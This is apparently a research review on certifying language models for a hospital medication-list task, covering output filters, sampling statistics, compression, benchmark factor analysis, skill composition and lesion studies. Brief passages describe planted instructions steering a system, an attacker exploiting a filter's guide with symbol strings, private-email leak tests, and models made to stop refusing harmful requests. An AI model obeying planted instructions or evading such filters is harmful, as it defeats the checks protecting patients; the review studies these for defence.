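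The team collected off-topic texts for each domain. For Shakespeare, these included film reviews and a Bible text chosen because its language resembles his. For medicine, they were questions on subjects such as geography. When the team set *k* so that the filter wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic samples, 95% of the off-topic texts had an atomic limit below 10⁻¹⁰. In the medical test, the median limit was about 24 orders of magnitude below the probability that the unfiltered model assigned to the same text after an ordinary prompt.

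A domain certificate is harder to get, because the worst text in the set determines it. In the medical test, reaching an ε of 10⁻⁵ meant rejecting 15% of good answers. On PubMedQA, a benchmark of questions about biomedical research, a question counted as correct only if the model chose the right option and the filter accepted the reference answer. The model scored 73.4% without the filter, 66.7% with ε at 10⁻⁵, and 47.7% with ε at 10⁻¹⁰.

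More drafts can recover some of the loss. With five drafts, the rate of wrong rejections roughly halved at looser settings of *k*, while the limit rose only fivefold. The general model is still useful alongside a safe guide because it can perform better. In a toy character-sorting task, a small model trained only on that task produced a valid result 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for the general model.

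### One answer or any answer

Emde and colleagues illustrate ε with a deployer that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one answer from a forbidden set per year. They recommend an ε of about 10⁻⁹. With about 315 million requests a year, one particular forbidden answer would then appear at most 0.3 times a year on average, so the recommendation is sound for a single answer.

The limit for a single answer does not hold for a set of answers. If the set contains 10,000 answers, the limit on the probability of producing any of them is 10,000 times higher, or 10⁻⁵ per request, which would allow about 3,150 a year. To guarantee an average of no more than one a year, the deployer would need an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹³, and the PubMedQA scores suggest that this would lead to many more answers being rejected.

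The real forbidden set is much larger than 10,000, because there are countless ways to word advice on tax fraud. If 25 different tokens could fill each of the ten positions in an off-topic answer in the example above, there would be about 10¹⁴ such answers. Each has a limit of about 10⁻¹⁴, so the limits add up to about 1. The true chance of an off-topic answer may be far lower, but the proof does not show this. The paper describes the sum over all forbidden answers as intractable and uses the worst single answer instead.

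Nobody can list every forbidden answer, so the team calculated even that worst case, ε, over a finite collection of off-topic texts. The guarantee is proved for every prompt, but whether ε holds for every forbidden answer depends on how well the collection represents the rest. For instance, an attacker might get the model to begin its answer with a string of symbols to which the guide happens to assign a high probability. The result would be a different answer with its own, possibly higher, limit.

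### What the filter leaves unchecked

A guide trained on medication lists could probably stop the hospital's product from drafting an email in response to a planted instruction, but it would be much less useful for blocking an incorrect medication list. Emde and colleagues expect that a guide with limited understanding often could not distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. For example, "atenolol: continued" and "atenolol: stopped" both look like entries in a medication list.

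The guide also evaluates an answer without its question. The paper's example is a tax chatbot that replies "Once a year" when someone asks how often to shower. That would be a good answer to a question about tax returns, so the filter may let it through. In the hospital, a correct list from another patient's letter would pass for the same reason. A limit on out-of-domain answers is therefore not evidence that the in-domain answers are accurate.

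The guarantee covers the system, including the filter, the guide and the chosen settings, and does not apply to the general model run without them. Like partitioning in aviation, the filter sits outside the component it guards. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) similarly verifies the ordinary computations around a model, but not the model itself.

The general model is also missing from the right-hand side of the formula, an advantage the paper does not stress. If the developer fine-tunes, compresses or replaces the model, the limit still holds, provided that the guide and settings stay the same and the filter sees the probabilities the new model samples from. The update may change how many good answers the filter rejects and the accuracy of those it accepts. A hospital that rents a model through a service that hides these probabilities could not run the filter.

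### Counting dangerous errors

Accuracy needs a different kind of evidence, usually from a random sample. The rule of thumb that about 3/*p* error-free letters exclude an error rate of *p* comes from an exact method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934.

Suppose an examiner draws *n* letters independently and finds *x* dangerous errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding *x* errors or fewer is the sum, for *i* from 0 to *x*, of

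C(*n*, *i*) · *p*ⁱ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* letters contain the errors. This chance shrinks as *p* grows. The Clopper-Pearson upper limit is the value of *p* at which it falls to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, a result this good would turn up less than one time in 20.

When the examiner finds no errors, only the first term, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, remains. Setting it to 5% with *p* at one in 1,000 gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or 2,994.2, so the test needs 2,995 error-free letters, close to the earlier estimate of 3,000. A test plan that allows one error needs 4,742 letters, and one that allows two needs 6,294. The 500-letter test in the earlier example is far too small. Even if a pharmacist judged all ten of its failures harmless, it would show only that the rate of dangerous errors is below about six in 1,000.

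A model that meets the standard can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is one in 2,000, half the rate allowed, it has only a 22% chance of processing 2,995 letters without an error. At one in 10,000, the chance is only 74%. A supplier will want either a model much better than the standard or a longer test that allows a few errors.

The examiner must also fix the test plan in advance. A model with a true error rate of exactly one in 1,000 passes the zero-error test 5% of the time. A supplier that ran 14 separate tests of such a model and showed the hospital only the best result would have about an even chance of showing a pass.

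Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, measured how much luck affects certification with small samples. The paper sets separate limits on wrong answers to answerable questions and on answers to questions that have no answer, a distinction the hospital could use for letters that leave a dose unclear. Wagner reran the whole procedure 100 times per model with different random splits of the data. A small Gemma model earned a certificate in 18 runs and an eight-billion-weight Llama in 68, so whether a model was certified depended heavily on which questions landed in which split. On fresh questions, the certified models never exceeded the limit for unanswerable questions, and they exceeded the limit for wrong answers in at most 5.6% of cases, or one in 18. The limits were loose, at 15% for unanswerable questions and 50% for wrong answers, because each test contained only about 20 questions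 that the model would get wrong.

### The sample sets the scope

The binomial formula requires only that the examiner draws each test letter independently from the same population as future letters, and it is not specific to medicine, letters or neural networks. The choice of population therefore determines the scope of the claim. A random sample of last year's typed English letters at the six hospitals supports a claim only about letters like those.

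Independence can fail without anyone noticing. Twenty letters that one doctor wrote from one template may all contain the same trap, so they provide less evidence than 20 separate letters. Also, probably none of last year's letters contained a planted instruction, so 2,995 clean results would be little evidence of how the model handles one. This is the main disadvantage of sampling compared with VALID's limit, which holds for hostile prompts as well as ordinary ones.

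A low error rate across the whole population may also hide a higher rate in one part of it. Suppose one hospital writes 5% of the group's letters, and the model makes a dangerous error in one in 100 of them and none elsewhere. The group's overall rate is then one in 2,000, half the permitted rate, but patients at that hospital face ten times the permitted risk. If the group wants a separate claim for each hospital, it needs 2,995 clean letters from each, or 17,970 in all. If it wants 95% confidence that all six claims are true, it has to divide the 5% chance of a false claim by six, which raises the requirement to 4,786 letters per hospital, or 28,716 in all.

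*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for describing and sampling prompts, which lets users specify exactly which population a test covers. The user supplies a graph, a network of items and the relations between them. For a medical test, the items might be drugs and diseases, and the relations "treats" and "is contraindicated for". The program picks a drug at random, then a disease the drug treats and another for which it is unsafe. It inserts these into a template to form a question whose answer is known from the graph. It repeats this as many times as the user asks, has a separate tool mark the model's answers, and calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval.

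An examiner can read such a program and see what the result covers. The guarantee holds only if the marking tools keep no memory between questions and do not change during the test. A hosted model would have to meet the same conditions, so an update during the test would invalidate the result.

Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to test two models that answer questions about images, Llava-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on scenes from a driving simulator. They asked the models whether the car needed to stop, whether a right turn was possible, and whether a building blocked the route. They drew 200 scenes for each combination of question and weather. The table gives the 95% intervals for the share of correct answers.

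| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right turn possible? | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Need to stop? | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Need to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |
| Building in the way? | Llava | 58–73% | 48–63% |
| Building in the way? | Qwen2-VL | 76–88% | 81–91% |

Rain eliminated nearly all of Qwen2-VL's correct answers about right turns. Chaudhary and colleagues call this a critical safety failure, although the correct answer was always "yes", so the model's error was to reject a safe turn. The same rain improved both models' answers about stopping. A certificate for one question in clear weather would have been a poor guide to the same question in rain, and rain's effect on one question would not have predicted its effect on another.

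Another experiment combines sampling with proof. The prompts tried to get a model to complete a text from the Enron email archive with a private email address. When Chaudhary and colleagues sampled one output per prompt, they put the chance of a safe output at 94% to 99% for both models they tested. They then used Beaver, a tool that calculates limits on the probability of a leak over all the outputs a model could give to a prompt. Averaged over ten tests of 50 prompts each, the chance of a safe output was only 52% to 76% for a small Qwen model, so private data would leak at least 24% of the time. Sampling had reflected only the model's default way of choosing tokens. For the hospital, that setting belongs in the scope along with the prompt and the model version.

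### After compression

A supplier may want to shrink a model after an examiner has tested it. Quantization does this by storing each weight with fewer bits, which slightly alters every weight. Evidence about the original model may therefore not apply to the quantized one.

Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, developed a method called CERTA that answers that question separately for each decision. Each decision is whether to accept or reject a medical term or answer that another model has extracted from a patient's case description. They built 2,500 decisions from the published cases of 2,484 patients and used half to set up the method and half to test it, with no patient in both halves. They compared compressed and original versions of 11 models with 7 to 72 billion weights.

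The compressed model scores "accept" and "reject" separately. If the gap between the scores is large enough, CERTA uses the compressed model's decision; otherwise, it passes the case to the original model. To find a safe cut-off for the gap, Lazem and Teahan try 50 of them. For each one, they count how often the two models disagreed on cases above it and calculate a Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the disagreement rate. Any of the 50 limits could be wrong by chance, so they divide the allowed 10% chance of a mistake by 50. They choose the lowest cut-off whose limit stays within the target, such as 5% disagreement.

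With the target at 5%, compressed versions with weights rounded to eight bits could handle at least 99.8% of decisions for every model. After simple rounding to four bits, two of the largest models could still handle more than 90% of decisions, but one smaller medical model could handle none. NF4, a better four-bit format, allowed every model to handle between 82% and 100% of decisions. It also cut the memory that the 70- and 72-billion-weight models needed from more than 140 gigabytes to about 42. On the held-out half of the data, disagreement stayed below 4%.

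One medical model, OpenBioLLM-70B, met the 5% target overall, but the original disagreed with 17.4% of its rejections. It rejected so few items that these disagreements barely affected the average. Lazem and Teahan therefore set separate cut-offs for "accept" and "reject". For three models, including this one, the method then sent every rejection to the original.

CERTA limits how often the compressed system disagrees with the original model, which may itself be wrong. An examiner can add the original's error rate to the rate of disagreement to get an upper limit on the compressed system's error rate. The hospital allows only one dangerous error in 1,000, and a 5% disagreement limit is 50 times that. With CERTA's settings, lowering the disagreement limit to one in 1,000 would take 6,212 decisions above the cut-off without a single disagreement, and any errors by the original would still push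 the combined limit over the hospital's allowance. Lazem and Teahan had 1,250 decisions to work with. Not every disagreement would be dangerous, but they have not yet asked clinicians to judge which ones are.

Suppliers usually offer much weaker evidence. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 claims from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documents that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. No claim came with a limit, set in advance, on how large a difference would still count as equivalent, or with the answers to individual questions on the tasks it relied on. Five came with too little information for any numerical check. Singh calls the claims unsupported but does not say they are false.

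The typical evidence is that two versions have almost the same average score, but gains on some questions can cancel out losses on others. Singh gathered 1,707 comparisons from public records and found that the share of questions on which one version was right and the other wrong was typically about five times the difference in scores. The scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the two versions got different questions right. A hospital could measure the same 98% score before and after compression while a different set of patients received wrong lists.

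To show that two versions are equivalent within a margin *m*, Singh tests both on the same questions. If *d* is the share of questions on which exactly one version is right, and the versions are equally accurate overall, the number of questions needed is about

((1.645 + 0.842) / *m*)² · *d*

The constants correspond to a 5% chance of wrongly declaring equivalence and an 80% chance of confirming it when it is real. With the median *d* in Singh's records, 12%, a margin of two percentage points requires 1,855 questions, and halving the margin quadruples that number.

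The hospital would need a margin of at most 0.1 percentage points, its whole allowance. Suppose that in two of every 1,000 letters, one version makes a dangerous error and the other does not. The formula then gives about 12,400 letters, roughly four times as many as a fresh zero-error test of the compressed version. When errors are rare, a fresh test can therefore require fewer letters than proving that nothing has changed.

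A certificate would also have to identify the exact compressed file, because a description such as "the eight-bit version" is too vague. Singh compared two four-bit methods, GPTQ and AWQ, which both use a sample of text to adjust the compression. Changing only the sample reversed which method scored higher in five of eight comparisons. Lazem and Teahan found that one eight-bit method produced garbled output on two of their largest models, although another way of rounding the same models to eight bits caused no trouble.

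The marking rule needs the same care. In one of Singh's tests, a different rule for extracting the final answer from the text raised a model's score from 23% to 57% on the same output.

### When the letters change

VALID and sampled tests respond differently to unfamiliar inputs. Emde and colleagues trained their medical guide model on PubMedQA, then tested the filter on exam-style medical questions from MMLU. The filter rejected many of these as off topic. The system scored 14.1% with ε at 10⁻¹⁰, and only 37.1% with ε at 1, where the domain certificate no longer rules anything out. The proof still held, but the system was much less useful. For a hospital, this is a fairly safe way to fail, because staff would notice that the system kept abstaining.

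A model tested only on a sample gives no such signal. If the letters change, it keeps producing lists in the right format, even though the 95% confidence no longer applies. Lazem and Teahan tested one kind of change, in the proportions of items to accept and reject. Their original data had equal numbers of each, which a real hospital would not have. When they varied the proportions, the overall limit on disagreement could fail, but the separate limits for "accept" and "reject" held because neither depends on those proportions.

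The hospital could copy this by separately testing each known kind of letter, such as letters that stop a drug and letters that only add one. If each kind meets the standard, so does any mixture of them. But this protects only against changes in the proportions of each kind. If the hospital adopts new record software that lays out doses differently, the earlier samples no longer represent its letters, and it has to repeat the tests.

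Someone must first notice the change. Suppose a pharmacist checks 250 random letters a month, or about 3,000 a year. If the rate of dangerous errors rises to one in 100, the pharmacist has a 92% chance of finding at least one within a month. If the rate doubles from the permitted one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, the chance is 39%. Even at the permitted rate, the pharmacist would find an error in about one month in five, so a single bad letter would not show whether the model had got worse.

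## What comparisons across models say about separate and combined skills

Every test described so far measures one task on one model. An examiner could use fewer letters if a model's scores on other tasks also counted as evidence. Public leaderboards list benchmark scores for thousands of models, and several research groups have used these scores to work out how many separate skills the models have. Their main tool is factor analysis, which psychologists developed to study human intelligence.

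### A small example of factor analysis

Suppose an examiner has tested many models on reading medication lists, translation and arithmetic. A correlation of 1 between two sets of scores means that they rise together along a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. Scores for lists and translation correlate at 0.72, lists and arithmetic at 0.63, and translation and arithmetic at 0.56.

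Factor analysis looks for a hidden quantity, called a factor, that could produce this pattern. It treats each score as

score = loading × factor + remainder

where the loading measures how strongly the test depends on the factor, and the remainder is specific to that test. If the scores are on a common scale and the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. Here, loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 reproduce all three correlations exactly. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance (the spread in its scores) that the factor accounts for, which is 81% for lists, 64% for translation and 49% for arithmetic.

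Suppose we add two tests, one on handwriting and one on diagrams, that correlate at 0.8 with each other but at only 0.1 with the rest. For a single factor to produce the 0.8, both tests would need loadings of about 0.9 on it. But handwriting and translation would then correlate at about 0.7 instead of 0.1, so explaining the data requires a second factor.

Real scores never fit this neatly, so the analyst needs a rule for when to stop adding factors. Under Kaiser's rule, the analyst keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than a single average test. Under Horn's parallel analysis, the factor must explain more variance than the matching factor in random data of the same shape.

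### One skill or eight

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis retained a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. This suggests that the ten benchmarks measure nearly the same thing.

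*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reviews three earlier studies that found more structure. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors, language modelling, reasoning and comprehension, but their sample was small and the factors fitted the data poorly. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found that grouping tests by the abilities psychologists distinguish in people did not fit the data, but that a general factor plus a narrower one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge did. Ruan and colleagues (2024) used principal component analysis, a related method that doesn't set aside the part of each score specific to one test. Kearns then analysed 19 sets of reasoning problems himself.

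Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, divided performance more finely, into eight skills that include reading long documents, specialist knowledge and precision. The skills often did not correspond to a test's subject or format. A mathematics test and a test of faithful summarising both fell under precision, while two question-answering tests fell under different skills. Medical exam questions fell under specialist knowledge rather than document reading. If that division is right, a high score on medical exams is weak evidence that a model reads discharge letters well.

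The most recent study, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), used 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks with software tools. Zhu tested whether these four measure a separate skill. Under the stopping rule he had fixed in advance, they did not.

| Study | Models | Tests | Factors kept | Variance accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | Largest: 33% of the variance that tests share |
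| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 2 | General factor: 66% of all variance |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | 3 | Largest: about 80% of all variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 | Largest: 72% of shared variance |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | All eight together: at least 85% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% of all variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 | Largest component: 79% of all variance |

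These results conflict less than they seem to. Zhu points out that the number of factors depends on the stopping rule as much as on the data. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule and a target of 85% of the variance. With their 44 tests, a factor passes Kaiser's rule if it accounts for more than 2.3% of the variance, whereas with ten tests it would need more than 10%. A modest skill that several of the 44 tests measure could therefore count as a factor in their study but not in one with ten tests.

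Maimon and colleagues also assumed that their eight skills were uncorrelated, so their method had to spread whatever all the tests have in common across those eight. Zhu allowed factors to correlate. When he forced the analysis to produce three factors, the four work-related benchmarks grouped together, but two of the three pairs of factors correlated at about 0.7. He regards this grouping as a refinement of one dominant factor.

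Correlations between tasks also depend on which models are compared. A sample that runs from tiny models to huge ones, or from 2019 to 2025, will show strong correlations because later and larger models are better at nearly everything. When Kearns corrected the scores for the number of weights in each model, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. He concludes that the general factor is largely a stand-in for size, but his figures are less clear. Including size and rescaling the scores to follow an S-shaped curve reduced the largest factor's share from 72% to 41%, but rescaling them without including size gave the same 41%.

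Companies rarely publish the sizes of their leading models, so Zhu corrected for release date instead. In the three-factor version, the correction lowered the largest factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%. With only 96 configurations (some were the same model with a different setting), the 95% interval for the change ran from a 33-percentage-point fall to a 5-point rise.

Skills may also be becoming less correlated as developers specialise, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) offers only weak evidence of this. It found that one component explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 on. The later group contained only four models, and if four models had random scores on four tests, the largest component would still explain around 60% of the variance on average.

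### Why correlated scores do not show entanglement

Suppose three developers each release a model. The models score 60, 75 and 90 on medication lists and 50, 65 and 80 on coding, so the scores on the two tasks are perfectly correlated. Two explanations fit these scores equally well. The two abilities may rely on the same weights in each model, so that damaging one would damage the other. Or each developer may have bought training data for both tasks in proportion to its budget, and the abilities may have little in common.

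Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes these possibilities as two worlds in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate and developers have to improve each one separately. They do so because customers want all of them, so benchmark scores would look much the same as in the deep world.

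Epoch AI found a small hint that how closely skills go together depends on what developers choose to focus on. After general capability, the next largest component in its data was highest for models that were good at operating software but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Models from Anthropic, which had concentrated on coding agents, had the five highest scores on this component. It was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI doesn't treat it as strong evidence.

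The lack of a correlation is no more informative. If every model scores 99% on spelling, spelling scores barely vary and cannot correlate strongly with anything, even though every model may rely on spelling to read a drug name.

Factor studies can't replace the coupling analysis that aviation requires, because they compare different systems and don't trace the effects of a change within a single system. Kearns calls his own results purely observational and suggests that future studies intervene inside models.

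### Predicting a skill that nobody tested

Correlated benchmarks can be used to predict each other's scores, whatever causes the correlation. Zhu hid each of the four work-related benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of the 11 explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and using three factors raised this to 81%. But the other three work-related benchmarks stayed in the data, so each prediction drew on tests of closely related skills. Zhu did not try the harder test of hiding all four at once.

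Maimon and colleagues used the same idea to run fewer tests. They ran a new model on 12 of their 44 tasks, estimated its level on eight skills, and used those estimates to predict its scores on the other tasks. In a trial with 20 models, the prediction error was unusually large for only one, a small, old model.

Such predictions would help a hospital choose which models to test. They would also help it spot suspicious results, such as a model doing far better on one public benchmark than its other scores suggest, perhaps because its training data included the questions. But they are much too imprecise for a certificate. The typical error of Zhu's simple average was 0.47 standard deviations. If candidate models' scores on the hospital's letters had a standard deviation of five percentage points, the prediction would typically be off by more than two points, while the hospital's allowance for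 dangerous errors is 0.1 points.

Some skills barely correlate with a model's average performance. Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models on visual pattern puzzles that require completing a grid of shapes. The scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' averages on 11 standard benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, but a buyer could hardly use the average to predict the puzzle score.

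The form of the input also made a large difference. In a game of searching boxes for hidden tokens, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 out of 1 when the researchers added to the image a text description that contained no new information about the game. A model could likewise perform differently on typed and scanned discharge letters with identical wording. The form of the answer also mattered. On the text version of the pattern puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56% when it chose from eight options and 39% when it wrote out the answer, while GPT-5 did better writing out its answer.

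### The number of combinations

Real tasks need several skills at once. For example, a letter might read "stop atenolol, start metoprolol at half the previous dose". To list the drugs correctly, a model has to recognise the stopped drug, work out which dose "previous" refers to and halve it. An examiner who has certified each skill separately still has to ask whether the model can combine them.

Combinations of skills soon become too numerous to test. A hundred skills make 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 3.9 million sets of four. The zero-error test for a rate of one in 1,000 takes 2,995 letters, so testing every pair would take 14.8 million letters and testing every triple would take 484 million.

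A narrow scope keeps the number of skill combinations manageable. If reading medication lists depends on eight skills, they form 28 pairs and 56 triples. A random sample of real letters also contains these combinations in their natural proportions, so the examiner doesn't have to list them. The sample can still miss rare combinations. If a combination appears in one letter in 5,000, a sample of 2,995 letters has a 55% chance of missing it.

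Evaluators could reasonably skip most of these tests if a general rule linked single skills to combinations. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) proposes one. It treats language as a large collection of short texts, each of which requires a small random set of skills to understand. A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on questions about the texts that need that skill, and its competence at a pair of skills is its success rate on texts that need both.

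They then use scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction errors shrink as developers increase its size and training data. A tenfold increase roughly halves the avoidable part of the error. Suppose a model makes serious mistakes on 10% of texts. If the texts are joined in random pairs, up to 20% of the joined texts contain a mistake, because either half may have one. After a tenfold increase in scale, the model makes mistakes on 5% of single texts and at most 10% of joined ones, so it does at least as well on joined texts as the smaller model did on single texts. Because each joined text draws on random pairs of skills, the mathematical guarantee that covered single skills now covers pairs. Another tenfold increase extends it to sets of four.

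The theory explains how a model could handle combinations that never occurred in its training data, but it wouldn't support a certificate. It guarantees that the model makes few errors on most skills or pairs of skills, but it doesn't identify any exceptions. A certificate for stopping one drug and halving another concerns a single combination, which could be an exception. The theory also assumes that texts mix skills at random, and it doesn't cover a change in the kind of text.

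*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tested how well models combine language skills. It used a list of 101 skills, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly unusual topics, such as sewing. For each question, a program picked a topic and a few skills at random, and the model had to write two or three sentences on the topic that used all the skills. Another model marked the result, and people spot-checked the marks.

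Most models of the time struggled to combine three skills, while GPT-4 did reasonably well with five. Yu and colleagues estimated that at least a third of GPT-4's correct answers with five skills combined skills and a topic in a way that did not appear in its training data. Some models that ranked above Llama 2 on a popular leaderboard scored below it on this test, which suggested that their developers had trained them for the leaderboard at the expense of general ability.

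Random selection makes this test practical but limits what the result means. With three skills, there are about 16.7 million possible questions, and Yu and colleagues drew 100 of them per model. This is enough to estimate an average success rate, but it gives almost no information about any one combination.

### Whether good parts make a good whole

Recent tests show that multiplying the success rates of a task's steps can greatly overestimate success on the whole task. The calculation assumes that the steps fail independently, so five steps at 99% each would give about 95% for the whole task.

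*Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) built web tasks from a fixed set of familiar parts and varied how many appeared together. When the number rose from three to eight, the success rate of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fell from 85% to 19%, and that of GPT-4o-mini fell from 97% to 46%. If the parts were equally hard and failed independently, the three-part results would imply rates of about 65% and 92% with eight parts, so most of the loss seems to come from combining the parts. The paper's method for simplifying the environment raised the eight-part rates to 61% and 88%, close to those estimates. Neither model was near the frontier in 2026, so stronger models might lose much less.

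*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) measured the problem more directly. In one task, the model is given a book and must name the year its author was born. The "compositionality gap" is the share of cases in which the model can name the author from the book and the birth year from the author, but gets the year wrong when given only the book. Press and colleagues documented this gap in GPT-3 models in 2022, and the newer paper confirmed it in later models.

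Similar failures occur in other settings. *Multimodal LLMs Do Not Compose Skills Optimally Across Modalities* (2025) found a gap in combining skills even on tasks that a model could solve by using one visual skill and then one text skill. The models in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) failed on combined tasks whose logical steps were intermixed.

An examiner can find out where such a failure arises. *STaD* (2026) broke benchmark problems into steps and helped six models with some of those steps. Some models could not do the individual steps reliably. Others could, but failed when they had to combine several skills. A third group seemed competent at every step in isolation but failed when they had to apply that knowledge in context. Models in all three groups can produce the same wrong medication list, but only those in the first group would fail an examination of separate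 skills.

Models also seem able to learn to combine skills. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) fine-tuned models on texts that used one, two or three skills, then tested them on combinations of up to five, including skills missing from the training texts. According to the review of earlier work in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, small models learned to combine skills this way and to generalise. If training can improve this ability, later training might also weaken it while the model still passes the test for each separate skill.

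### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Combinations of skills are also part of a dispute about whether anyone can predict what the next model will be able to do. In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported "emergent" abilities, which larger models had and small ones lacked. In an example Kearns cites, models could not do modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders) until training took about 10²² operations, when accuracy suddenly began to rise. Also in 2022, Ganguli and colleagues described the problem this creates for policy, which is that overall improvement is predictable but particular abilities can surprise even a model's developers.

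Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that the way researchers score a task can create the jump. Suppose a task has ten steps, and an answer counts only if all ten are right. As a model's accuracy on each step improves steadily, its score on the whole task stays near zero and then shoots up:

| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all ten steps are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
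| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

Progress that looks gradual when the steps are measured would look like a sudden new ability to someone who measured only complete answers. Arora and Goyal likewise prefer the term "slow emergence" for most tasks.

A jump could still be real. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) treats skills as points in a network, with a link between two skills if the model can combine them. In a random network, almost all points sit in small, separate clusters until the average number of links per point passes one, after which a single large cluster forms quickly. This cluster contains 58% of the points at an average of 1.5 links and 94% at an average of three. The chance that five randomly chosen skills all lie in it rises from 7% to 74%. In such a network, a task that needs five skills can become possible quite abruptly even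 though links accumulate steadily. Tasks that mix skills of different levels improve more smoothly, because their parts become possible at different times.

Forecasts have improved, but unevenly. Ruan and colleagues used the scores of weaker models on several benchmarks to predict how stronger ones would do on harder tasks, including some that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. Kearns ran a similar test on each of his 19 tasks, fitting a forecast to the lowest 80% of scores and using it to predict the top 20%. Forecasts from model size alone had an average squared error of 3.56, on a rescaled measure of accuracy. A version of Ruan's method reduced this to 1.47 and Kearns's own to 1.16, although the difference between the last two could easily be due to chance.

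Error varied widely between tasks, and two of the 19 produced about half of the total for Kearns's method. One involved working out a sequence of events, and the other deciding who is telling the truth in a chain of statements. Kearns links the first to a skill found mostly in the largest models, so the forecasts did badly on the kind of ability that matters most here, one that weaker models mostly lack.

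The dispute affects any certificate that lists what a model cannot do. If abilities do appear suddenly, a model's failure on a test is little evidence that a slightly larger successor would also fail. The list would then have to name one exact set of weights and expire when the developer replaces them.

If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, the examiner can get some warning by measuring the steps as well as the whole task. The certificate could then report how close the model came. Saying only that the model "cannot" do the task would be misleading. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes the ten-step task in only 2.8% of attempts, but a user who tries ten times has a 25% chance of at least one success, which would refute the claim.

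The compositionality gap weakens a claim that a model can do a combined task, but the model may still help someone do it. A user can ask for the author, then use that name in a second question to get the year. Before listing a task as beyond a model, an examiner should therefore also ask for each step separately and join the answers by hand.

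## What happens to other abilities when one is removed

To test whether two abilities depend on each other inside one model, researchers can damage one and measure the other. Comparing scores across models cannot show this. Neurologists have long used the same reasoning to study patients with brain damage. In 1957, Scoville and Milner described a man who could barely form lasting memories after brain surgery but could hold a few digits in mind. In 1969, Warrington and Shallice described a man with the opposite problem, who could repeat only a digit or two but learned new material normally. Either case alone might mean only that one task is harder, so any damage affects it first. Together they form a double dissociation, which is much better evidence that the two abilities rely on partly separate mechanisms.

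Researchers can lesion a language model by setting chosen weights to zero (pruning) or by training it further to fail at a task. Collateral damage is any loss in the abilities they meant to keep. *PreUnlearn* (2026) separates damage within the same domain from damage in unrelated domains. For example, a model whose knowledge of dangerous virology has been removed might also give worse answers about vaccines, which is damage within the same domain, or misread medication lists, which is damage in an unrelated one.

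A lesion may also disrupt one test and leave the underlying ability intact. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for attention heads (components that pass information between words) whose removal makes a model's text resemble the speech of people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. The search covered two tasks separately, one about Cinderella and one about a sandwich. Of 18 lesions compared across the two tasks, only one produced the intended impairment on both. Anyone who claims to have removed an ability therefore needs to test for that ability on tasks not used to find the lesion.

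### Pruning harmful answers

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed lesion study so far. It tests whether a model's ability to answer harmful requests depends on weights that its other abilities don't need. The models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion.

The team first collected 412 harmful requests, together with harmful answers from versions of the models that no longer refused. They then gave every weight *W* a score:

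score = *W* × slope of the loss with respect to *W*

The loss rises as the harmful answer becomes less likely. If a weight is 0.5 and the slope is −0.2, the score is their product, −0.1, and setting the weight to zero should raise the loss by about 0.1. Strongly negative scores therefore mark weights that support harmful answers. The score is an estimate because the slope may change as the weight moves to zero.

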